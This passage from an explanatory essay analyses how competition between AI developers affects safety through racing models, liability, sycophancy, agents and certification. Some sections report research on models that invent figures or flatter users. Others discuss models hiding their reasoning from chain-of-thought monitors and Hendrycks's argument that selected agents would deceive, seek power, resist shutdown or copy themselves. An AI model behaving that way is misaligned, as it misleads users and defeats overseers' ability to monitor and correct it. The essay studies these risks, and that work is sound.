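| Only its own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 45% |

If two teams know nothing about their own or each other's skill, both choose full safety, because differences in skill will probably decide the race anyway. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it would almost certainly lose otherwise. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead over the next team allows, which is almost none in a close race.

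Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that this race is static, so teams can't observe and respond to their rivals, for example by slowing down when another team does. Whether teams can respond to each other matters a great deal for whether information is dangerous.

### Releasing now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study the timing of release directly. Two developers each have a system that may be unsafe, and the game has two periods:

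1. Each developer either releases its system in the first period or holds it back and tests it privately.
2. An early release shows everyone whether that system is safe. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe, and its developer then withdraws it.
3. A private test never fails a safe system, but it catches an unsafe one only some of the time.
4. In the second period, a developer that waited decides whether to release, based on its own test and on what happened to its rival.

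If 55% of such systems are unsafe and the test catches 80% of those, a system that passes still has about a 20% chance of being unsafe (0.11/0.56). The rival's experience adds information because developers build their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one system makes a flaw in the other more likely.

Two developers that release together split the market equally. If one releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other releases.

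A simpler game shows how rivalry can push developers to release too early. Suppose two developers each earn 5 if both wait and 3 if both release now. If only one releases, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Each developer then earns more by releasing, whether the other waits (6 instead of 5) or releases (3 instead of 1). Both therefore release and earn 3, although they would each have earned 5 if both had waited.

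If releasing alone earns only 4, each developer wants to do what its rival does. Both waiting is stable, because a developer that released alone would earn 4 instead of 5. Both releasing is also stable, because a developer that waited alone would earn 1 instead of 3. A developer should release if it thinks the chance that its rival will release is more than one in three. Fear of being left behind can therefore start a race, even though each developer would wait if it were confident that the other would too.

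### What the head start is worth

In Choi and colleagues' model, these payoffs come from two quantities. One is the expected loss from releasing an untested system in the first period. The other is the expected gain from a head start, which is the chance that both systems are safe times the extra market share that the early developer keeps. (If the rival's system is unsafe, a perfect test keeps it off the market and the head start makes no difference.)

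A developer that releases alone bears the whole expected loss, while one that releases alongside its rival has half the market and so bears half the loss. With perfect testing, both developers therefore release if the gain is larger than the whole loss, and both wait if the gain is smaller than half the loss. If the gain is between these two amounts, both releasing and both waiting are stable outcomes.

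The following figures assume that a safe system earns a profit of 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its developer 1 in liability, and an early developer keeps 80% of the market. The correlation between the two systems' risks is 0.5.

| Chance that a system is unsafe | Expected loss from early release | Expected gain from a head start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.107 | Both release |
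| 55% | 0.10 | 0.098 | Both waiting and both releasing are stable |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.084 | Both wait |

The race gets worse when the developers' systems are more similar. At a 55% risk, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 1 increases the gain to 0.135, and both developers release. At a correlation of 1, a developer whose own system is safe knows that its rival's is too, so it expects a competitor in the second period and has more reason to get ahead of it.

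The race also depends heavily on how many early customers stay. If a developer that released early kept only 55% of the market, its gain at a 52% risk would be about 0.018, and both developers would wait. The overlap in Ramp's payment records suggests that the advantage of releasing early may be modest for ordinary business customers, but could be larger for AI agents that learn a user's habits.

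### Three regimes as the danger rises

With imperfect tests, developers can also release too late for their own good. Choi and colleagues find three regimes when liability equals one period's profit, both periods count equally, and developers settle on the better of two stable outcomes. The ranges below come from applying their conditions to an early developer that keeps 80% of the market:

- **From 50% to about 62% unsafe:** a race to the bottom can occur. Both developers release early although they would earn more together by waiting.
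- **From about 62% to 73%:** too few developers may release early. Both would gain if their systems went into use and revealed what tests miss, but each can gain by letting the other go first.
- **Above 73%:** both wait, which is also what they would have agreed to do.

Below 50%, an untested release is profitable on average even in the first period, so the developers have no joint reason to wait. Within the lower two ranges, each distortion occurs only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. If fear of being left behind can determine which stable outcome the developers reach, a race can also occur in the middle range.

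"Too few" here means too few to maximize the developers' joint profit. If a catastrophe would do enough damage to everyone else, the public is better off when both developers wait, whatever their reasons.

These percentages look far too high for a commercial product because liability in the example is so low. A developer breaks even on an untested release when the chance of a catastrophe is 1/(1 + L), where L is its liability as a multiple of one period's profit. If L is 99, the break-even risk is 1%. The order of the regimes is more informative than the percentages.

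Better testing can widen or narrow the gap between what the two developers do and what they would agree to do, because it makes waiting more attractive both to each developer alone and to the two of them together.

### How much liability is enough?

For a single developer, Choi and colleagues give an exact condition for private and social incentives to match:

L = D/(1 + C)

D is the total harm from an unsafe system and C is the benefit to consumers from a safe one, both as multiples of the developer's profit.

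Suppose a safe system earns its developer 1 and gives consumers 2, while an unsafe one does harm of 12. For society, an untested release breaks even when the chance that the system is unsafe is 20%, since 0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12. The developer receives a third of the benefit, so its break-even point is also 20% if it bears a third of the harm, which is 4. With a liability of only 1, it would release at any risk up to 50%. With full liability of 12, it would not release a system with a risk above about 8%, and consumers would lose some systems worth having.

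Full liability, where the developer pays for all the harm it causes, is therefore too strict in this model, but only because the developer can't charge for all the good it does.

The condition aligns two developers' joint interest with society's, but it doesn't stop a race, because each can still gain by getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend policies that reduce the first-mover advantage or make AI systems less alike, such as support for open-weight models. (In Tsoy's model, however, open-weight models generally make products less safe.) If those policies aren't enough, they suggest direct rules on release.

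In their model, developers can test a system's safety but can't improve it. The model also assumes, optimistically, that developers can withdraw an unsafe system after one period. That holds for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that someone has already copied or used to build a weapon.

### Racing for something that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

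The paper also identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms race despite the expected loss because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they joined the race.

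Joining a dangerous race can be rational for a firm, as an invented example shows. Suppose four firms are racing, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 100. A fifth firm that stays out expects to lose 50. If it joins, the risk rises to 52%, but it gets a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 100 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to 52 − 9.6, or about 42, so it joins. Yet even a firm certain to win the prize if there were no catastrophe would expect to lose 4, since 0.48 × 100 − 0.52 × 100 = −4.

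This could help explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while building the technology. A firm in this position would welcome a rule that slowed everyone down. But the model doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, and a rule that suits existing firms may also keep new ones out.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on safety as well as speed. Restricting access to computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms.

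### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents a quantitative model of three developers racing from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster capability research leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger of later systems, and a catastrophe at any developer ends the prospects of all three.

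The developers also compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of the value at stake. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If its two rivals are level with each other, a developer with that head start wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

A developer accepts another month of delay if that month reduces the danger by enough. With a common speed limit chosen to maximize the developers' joint payoff, the required reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) is 0.25 percentage points, the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. A racing developer requires 8.25 points, made up as follows:

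- **Waiting for profits:** 0.25 points, as before.
- **Danger to rivals:** another 0.50 points, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- **The contest:** 7.5 points, because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

The research shares, durations and risks that follow are very different. (The 37 months in the third row comes from applying the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

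| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule sets their speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
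| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total. If developers first have to account for all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards contributes only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is about 65%.

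The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first and 44% when averaged over both orders.

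These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the author chose the strength of the contest so that three developers would race at the assumed speed. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from that choice. The author responds that the other two motives add up to only 0.75 points, far too little to explain racing at that speed. But if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed research share.

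The model also suggests that developers would race faster if they did more safety work, which would offset part of the benefit. If every developer devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to about 54%. For the same reason, the paper expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

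### When developers can watch each other

Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a rule. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow development purely for profit. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the maximum development speed, and danger arises only when the leading company gets ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. A catastrophe ends both companies' profits.

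Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 15% and g is one half, and that being ahead of safety research carries a constant yearly risk. The formulas then give three ranges:

| Yearly risk when ahead of safety research | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Both race |
| 2.5% to 10% | Either both race or both keep pace with safety research |
| Above 10% | Both keep pace; always racing is no longer stable |

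The lower limit on the risk is (1 − g)(α − β). If both companies race instead of keeping pace, their profits grow 2.5 percentage points faster, so a risk below this limit is worth taking even for the two companies together. The upper limit is (1 − g)α. A company whose rival will race regardless loses 10 percentage points of growth by slowing down, so it slows down only if the risk is above the upper limit.

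In the middle range, each company would earn more if both kept pace, but neither can make that happen alone. This resembles the earlier game in which releasing alone earned 4. Faster safety research helps because companies then give up less growth by slowing down. If g rises to three quarters, both limits fall by half.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that races secretly builds a lead before its rival finds out, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. If future profits are discounted at 8% a year and the yearly risk is 3%, the formulas imply that racing secretly becomes worthwhile once the delay between internal progress and public release exceeds about 14 months. At a yearly risk of 5%, the threshold is about six years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

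*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can each stop developing a technology only once and permanently, where the danger comes from developing the technology rather than having it. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there can be a stable outcome in which neither stops and catastrophe is certain.

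Trust also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, both stopping at once and both racing forever are stable outcomes. Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can then make stopping unstable, because each company would rather wait for proof than stop first. Stopping becomes stable again once news is fast enough.

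In these models, developers hold back only because a catastrophe would hurt them too. If it harmed only other people, racing would be the only stable outcome at any level of danger. The models therefore give more reason to expect restraint over disasters that would destroy the industry than over fraud or harassment, which a developer can easily survive.

### What strengthens or weakens the race

| Condition | Effect on the race | Evidence and exceptions |
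|---|---|---|
| A larger first-mover advantage | Stronger | Found by Choi and colleagues and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* |
| More developers | Usually stronger | Each developer may slow down if every newcomer adds a fixed amount of danger, though total risk still rose in the calculated cases |
| More similar systems | Usually stronger | Similarity can also make developers wait to learn from a rival's release |
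| More danger to developers themselves | Usually weaker | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may race even at an expected loss |
| Faster progress in safety research | Disputed | Easier to keep pace with, but it can also tempt developers to speed up |
| Better information about rivals | Disputed | Dangerous if teams decide once, usually helpful if they can respond |
| Immediate sharing of all capability research | Weaker | Nobody can get ahead, but real releases come late and leave things out |
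| One developer slowing down alone | Disputed | Depends on how rivals respond |
| A speed limit for every developer | Weaker | Somebody has to enforce it |

The disagreement about the effects of information on rivals' progress comes mostly from different assumptions about how developers can respond to it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns of a close rival can only respond by cutting its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can also hold back when its rival does. AI companies release products repeatedly and can change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's models probably fit them better. But a developer that believes the next release will decide everything is in a situation close to the one-shot race, and news of a rival's progress could lead it to cut safety.

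The models also differ on how safety research affects racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress in safety research lets companies develop faster without extra danger, which makes it easier to keep pace. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, developers race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets roughly 26–34% of the benefit. The risk still falls, so this is only an argument against relying on safety research alone.

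It is less clear how rivals respond when one developer slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down too if the developer can credibly commit to more caution. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, with three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is more than three times what each developer has at stake apart from it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the response depends on which of the two stable outcomes the companies expect. A careful developer that delays a release therefore cannot be sure whether its rivals will slow down or speed up, and the pauses and delays of 2026 offer only a few cases to judge from.

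## Which safety features does competition erode?

Competition can erode safety features other than testing time. Even a developer in no hurry to release may train its models on what customers choose, and customers sometimes choose what makes a model less safe. Competition also affects basic design, such as whether an AI system gives advice or acts by itself. The features most at risk are those that reduce sales or speed, or use computing power, and whose absence customers don't notice.

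### Training on what an audience chooses

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns directly from success in a market. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, with 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each time, they gave the model a factual text, such as a product description, and instructed it to stay faithful to that text.

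The training had three steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Twenty simulated people commented on both messages and chose one. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, played all of them from short character descriptions. (One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)
3. The model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

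El and Zou then had each trained model compete against the same model without the training on 1,024 new items per task. After the second version of the training, Llama won about 56% of the choices in sales, 55% in elections and 52% on social media. Qwen won 58% on social media and 53% in elections, but barely more than half in sales.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. The next table shows how often it found them before and after the same training.

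| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements in populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign statements with invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Posts with invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

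Some of these increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Qwen's posts with invented figures rose by 189%, which is about 32 extra posts in 1,024. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three extra pitches. The paper's abstract reports that 14% alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3 percentage points increased misleading pitches by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of all pitches.

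Llama's social media posts are the exception. Training reduced the share with invented figures by 29%, even though the simulated readers liked the posts better. Llama had started with nearly five times as many such posts as Qwen, and after training the share was around 5% for both models. The readers evidently didn't always reward invented figures.

Misleading content can't explain most of the gain in sales either. Training raised the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would account for less than 0.2 points of a gain of almost 6 points. A seller could probably have discarded them and kept nearly all the extra sales, so the alignment tax of honesty was very small here. The checks may have missed vaguer exaggeration, such as a reference to "high-quality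 materials", which might have won more customers. By the same reasoning, though, populist language could account for up to half of Qwen's gain in elections.

So the experiment is better evidence that honesty was neglected than that there is a hard trade-off between honesty and sales. The training rewarded only popularity, and some honesty was lost because nothing protected it.

### How far the result carries over to real markets

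El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on 38 people. Participants saw pairs of pitches, one by the trained Llama model and one by the original, and chose which would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. The simulated customers therefore seem to have predicted people's taste in sales pitches fairly well. But 19 people judged each pair, so the 925 choices are not independent, and nobody spent any money. The test also measured only how persuasive the pitches were, not whether people preferred the misleading ones, and it didn't cover the campaign statements or the posts.

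The rise in problems depended partly on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the character descriptions with demographic details such as age and income, populist language still rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Invented figures in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%.

The measures are also imprecise. One post counted as disinformation because it gave a death toll of 80 where the article had "at least 78". Phrases such as "fight for the people" counted as populist, and not everyone would call populist language a safety failure.

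A more important limit is that the simulated customers never receive the product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer who received hard plastic could return it, write a bad review and avoid the seller. In Klein and Leffler's account, the prospect of losing future business in this way keeps sellers honest. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalize invented claims. Voters and readers have weaker remedies, because they may never learn that a figure was false, and much of the harm from a misinformed vote falls on other people.

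However, AI assistants may come to do some people's shopping. A seller's model would then be writing for other models, much as in the experiment. Models larger than the two that El and Zou trained might stay closer to the facts, or they might mislead in ways that are harder to detect.

One safeguard did hold when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the other two. The refusal probably cost OpenAI very little, and customers can train an open-weight model instead, as El and Zou did for their main experiment.

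### Flattery

A model can become less safe without telling outright lies, for example through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or praise them too much. Pleasing answers are often good answers, which is why training on people's ratings made InstructGPT so much more useful. But a user who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother may give a higher rating to an assistant that takes his side, even when that isn't a good answer, and his brother doesn't get to rate it. Fortune (2026) cites earlier Anthropic research, which found that sycophancy is widespread among AI assistants and probably comes partly from the preferences of the people who judge their answers.

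OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, for this reason in April 2025. The update made the model flatter people, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

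OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

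A small change in the mixture of training signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 60 on users' ratings and 80 on all the other signals combined, while a flattering answer scores 70 and 72. If users' ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 72 to 71.2. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 71 to 70, and training will push the model towards flattery.

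Before the release, users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to block future releases over problems of this kind even when users' reactions were good, which means overriding the signal that normally guides a market.

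### What flattery does to people who like it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how common flattery is and what it does. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did when answering the same requests for advice. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

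They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in such a quarrel and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight rounds. The table shows how people who received flattery differed from the others.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
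|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labeled as coming from a person or from AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a neutral tone nor the AI label reduced these effects.

People preferred the flattering assistant. In two of the experiments, participants rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6–9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). They called the assistant objective or fair about equally often whether or not it flattered them, so they didn't seem to recognize the flattery.

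The live experiment probably overstates how much flattery would gain a developer. The researchers had instructed its other assistant to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so it was not a balanced adviser. People may like a tactful, honest assistant nearly as much as a flattering one. Nobody had independently judged these real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Saying after a single conversation that one would return is also weaker evidence than returning.

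The second problem doesn't apply to the imagined quarrels. The forum had already decided who was at fault, and people still preferred the assistant that contradicted its verdict. Flattery therefore undermines the cycle in which trust leads people to choose safer assistants, because users' trust grew in the assistant that gave them worse advice.

The withdrawn update caused a public backlash within days, which shows that users will accept only so much flattery. The milder flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured was widespread among the leading models and caused no comparable reaction. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes to reduce sycophancy, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended personal advice. Competition for users may therefore keep flattery just below the level that annoys them. Firms that buy AI to check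 their own plans have more reason to pay for candor, since they lose money on a bad plan.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

Unlike an agent, an advisory AI system only suggests actions. A person has to carry them out and can refuse any that are dangerous. Keeping AI advisory is therefore a safety feature, but competition may quickly remove it.

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect AI agents to outcompete tool AIs. First, people are slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its AI act without approval will outpace one that requires it. Second, agents should become more capable, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that can only answer questions.

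To illustrate the first reason, suppose a task has 100 steps, and an employee paid $60 an hour needs a minute to approve each one. Approval costs $100 and adds an hour and 40 minutes to a job that the AI could finish in five minutes. If the AI working alone has a 1% chance of doing $5,000 of damage to the firm, approval saves the firm at most $50 on average, so the firm will drop it. If the same accident would also do $20,000 of damage to strangers, approval is worth up to $250 to the firm and the strangers combined, but the firm will still drop it.

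The firm can still keep some control, however. Perhaps only five of the steps, such as payments and deletions, cannot be undone. Approving just those costs $5, and if it prevents 80% of the expected damage, it saves the firm $40. In this example, competition favors human approval of only the few irreversible steps over approval of every step. Gwern's argument is therefore stronger against purely advisory systems than against agents with some human control, at least when the firm bears enough of the damage and can tell in advance which steps are dangerous.

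Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and colleagues proposed a different answer in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions in the world. It would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, including how uncertain it is. Researchers could use it to develop and test hypotheses. It could also estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the agent could proceed only if that chance was low enough.

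This use partly avoids Gwern's first objection, because the non-agentic system doesn't have to replace agents and a person doesn't have to approve each step. A developer could sell the system together with an agent. His second objection still applies if a system that never acts learns more slowly, because the non-agentic system has to predict the consequences of the agent's plans. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can keep up with the most capable agents.

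Commercial pressure would also affect how strict the checker is. If blocking an action costs a firm $10 and the harm would cost it $1,000, the firm gains by blocking actions with more than a 1% chance of harm (10/1,000). If the harm would also cost people outside the firm $9,000, the right limit is 0.1% (10/10,000). A firm that considers only its own losses will therefore allow actions with up to ten times the right limit of risk, even with a perfect checker.

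### Reasoning that people can read

A reasoning model's chain of thought is in ordinary language, so a person or another model can read it and look for plans to cheat or cause damage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organizations, argues that developers should preserve this unusual chance to catch misconduct. The researchers reasoned that on hard enough tasks, a model needs the written text as working memory, so it can't easily keep all of its planning out of the text.

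They also warned that the chance could disappear in several ways. Training that rewards only correct final answers may let a model's written reasoning drift away from language people understand. Training that punishes bad-looking thoughts may teach a model to hide them while it keeps misbehaving. A developer could also build a model that reasons in internal numbers and writes out little or nothing. The researchers recommended using written reasoning alongside other safeguards, and did not claim that it is always complete or honest. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train or release a model.

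Developers would be tempted to use hidden reasoning if it cost less. Suppose a developer answers 100 billion requests a year at one cent of computing each, and a model with hidden reasoning could do the same work for half as much. Readable reasoning then has an alignment tax of $500 million a year. A rival that switched could lower its prices, and its customers would notice only faster, cheaper answers. Many customers already see just a summary of a model's reasoning, so few would miss the original. Readable reasoning is therefore among the features that buyers do not notice.

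Developers have their own reasons to keep a model's reasoning readable. When a model fails a test or learns to cheat during training, its written reasoning can help engineers find out why, and they would work more slowly without it. If hidden reasoning turns out to be much cheaper, however, the savings could outweigh this benefit. The joint paper could also help, because it shows that researchers at rival companies value readable reasoning. But a recommendation does not stop any company from switching first, and once one had switched, the others would be under more pressure to follow.

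### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects competition to go further and fill the world with selfish AI agents. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, some must survive and multiply more than others, and their offspring must inherit the traits responsible. AI development meets all three, because models differ, some win more users, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later models. Natural selection usually favors creatures that put their own survival and reproduction first, so Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

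Competition can erode safety features even if nobody wants it to. In one of Hendrycks's examples, some firms tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell them not to get caught. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and rivals will be tempted to copy the instruction. Firms also stop checking agents that have worked well for months, which gives people less influence over what the next agents are like.

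Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ, breeders let only some of them reproduce, and puppies inherit their parents' traits. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because breeders wouldn't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, but when people decide which individuals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want.

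By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated. People at OpenAI designed, trained and released both GPT-4 and GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Developers also borrow ideas from each other and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which makes AI development less like natural evolution, where small changes pass mainly from parents to offspring.

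Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a competitive industry that has become much safer. Airlines want a reputation for safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. But Boudry and Friederich credit regulation and liability as well as customers, so neither case shows that a market alone selects for safety. Plane crashes also harm the airline's own customers, whereas much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never bought it.

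Boudry and Friederich emphasize that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe" either. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Even well-meaning breeders can get results they didn't intend, such as poisonous crops, because they don't fully understand how traits arise. AI developers have a similar problem because they can't fully explain how their models work.

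The domestication argument answers Hendrycks's claim that competition will produce selfish AI by default. It offers much less reassurance about flattery or misleading sales pitches, because those traits can arise when people do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich joke that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears and soft fur. An assistant that praises its users spreads for much the same reason. Developers keep the traits that users approve of, so flattery can spread without anyone deliberately choosing it.

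People can also select only on "external and visible characters", as Darwin put it in a remark that Boudry and Friederich quote, while nature acts on every internal organ. An AI system that understood how its developers were choosing among models might therefore hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection is circular. For natural selection to cause the selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

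However, Karnofsky's concern about hidden failures doesn't depend on selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI deception could be catastrophic in ways unrelated to natural selection, but they leave those cases aside.

They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and began to copy themselves and compete for money and computing power, natural selection could favor the selfish ones, as it does among animals that have gone feral. Human control over copying is therefore the safety feature their argument depends on most. Customers have little reason to ask for it, since an agent that can start extra copies of itself whenever it needs help might finish their work sooner.

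## Can certificates show buyers which AI systems are safe?

Competing companies are most likely to leave out safety features whose absence customers don't notice. If a competent inspector certified the AI systems that had these features, customers could pay for the features without having to check for them. Certificates have helped buyers in some industries and misled them in others. The difference seems to depend largely on who chooses the inspector and what the inspector gains by being strict.

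### Lemons and signals

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, while the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't accept less than $8,000, so they withdraw them from sale. Only lemons remain, and once buyers realize this, the price falls to $4,000. No good cars sell, even though each is worth $2,000 more to a buyer than to its owner.

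Economists call it adverse selection when buyers' inability to judge quality drives out good sellers. Jin and Leslie apply this argument to restaurants in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Diners can't easily judge how clean a kitchen is, so a restaurant may earn nothing extra by keeping its kitchen clean and has little reason to do so. A careful AI developer faces a similar problem, though it is more likely to start taking less care than to leave the market.

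Michael Spence's 1973 solution was for good sellers to prove their quality by doing something that bad sellers would find harder or more expensive. In his example, employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful, but only if able people find it easier to complete.

A safety certificate separates safe sellers from unsafe ones if the extra revenue it brings is more than it costs a safe seller to get, but less than it would cost an unsafe seller.

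Suppose certification adds 3 to a seller's revenue. It costs a safe seller 1 in fees and paperwork, and an unsafe seller 4 because that seller also has to fix its product or fool the inspector. A safe seller gains 2 by certifying and an unsafe one would lose 1, so only safe sellers certify. If a lenient certifier cuts the unsafe seller's cost to 2, that seller gains 1 by certifying. Everyone then certifies, and buyers can't use the certificate to tell safe sellers from unsafe ones.

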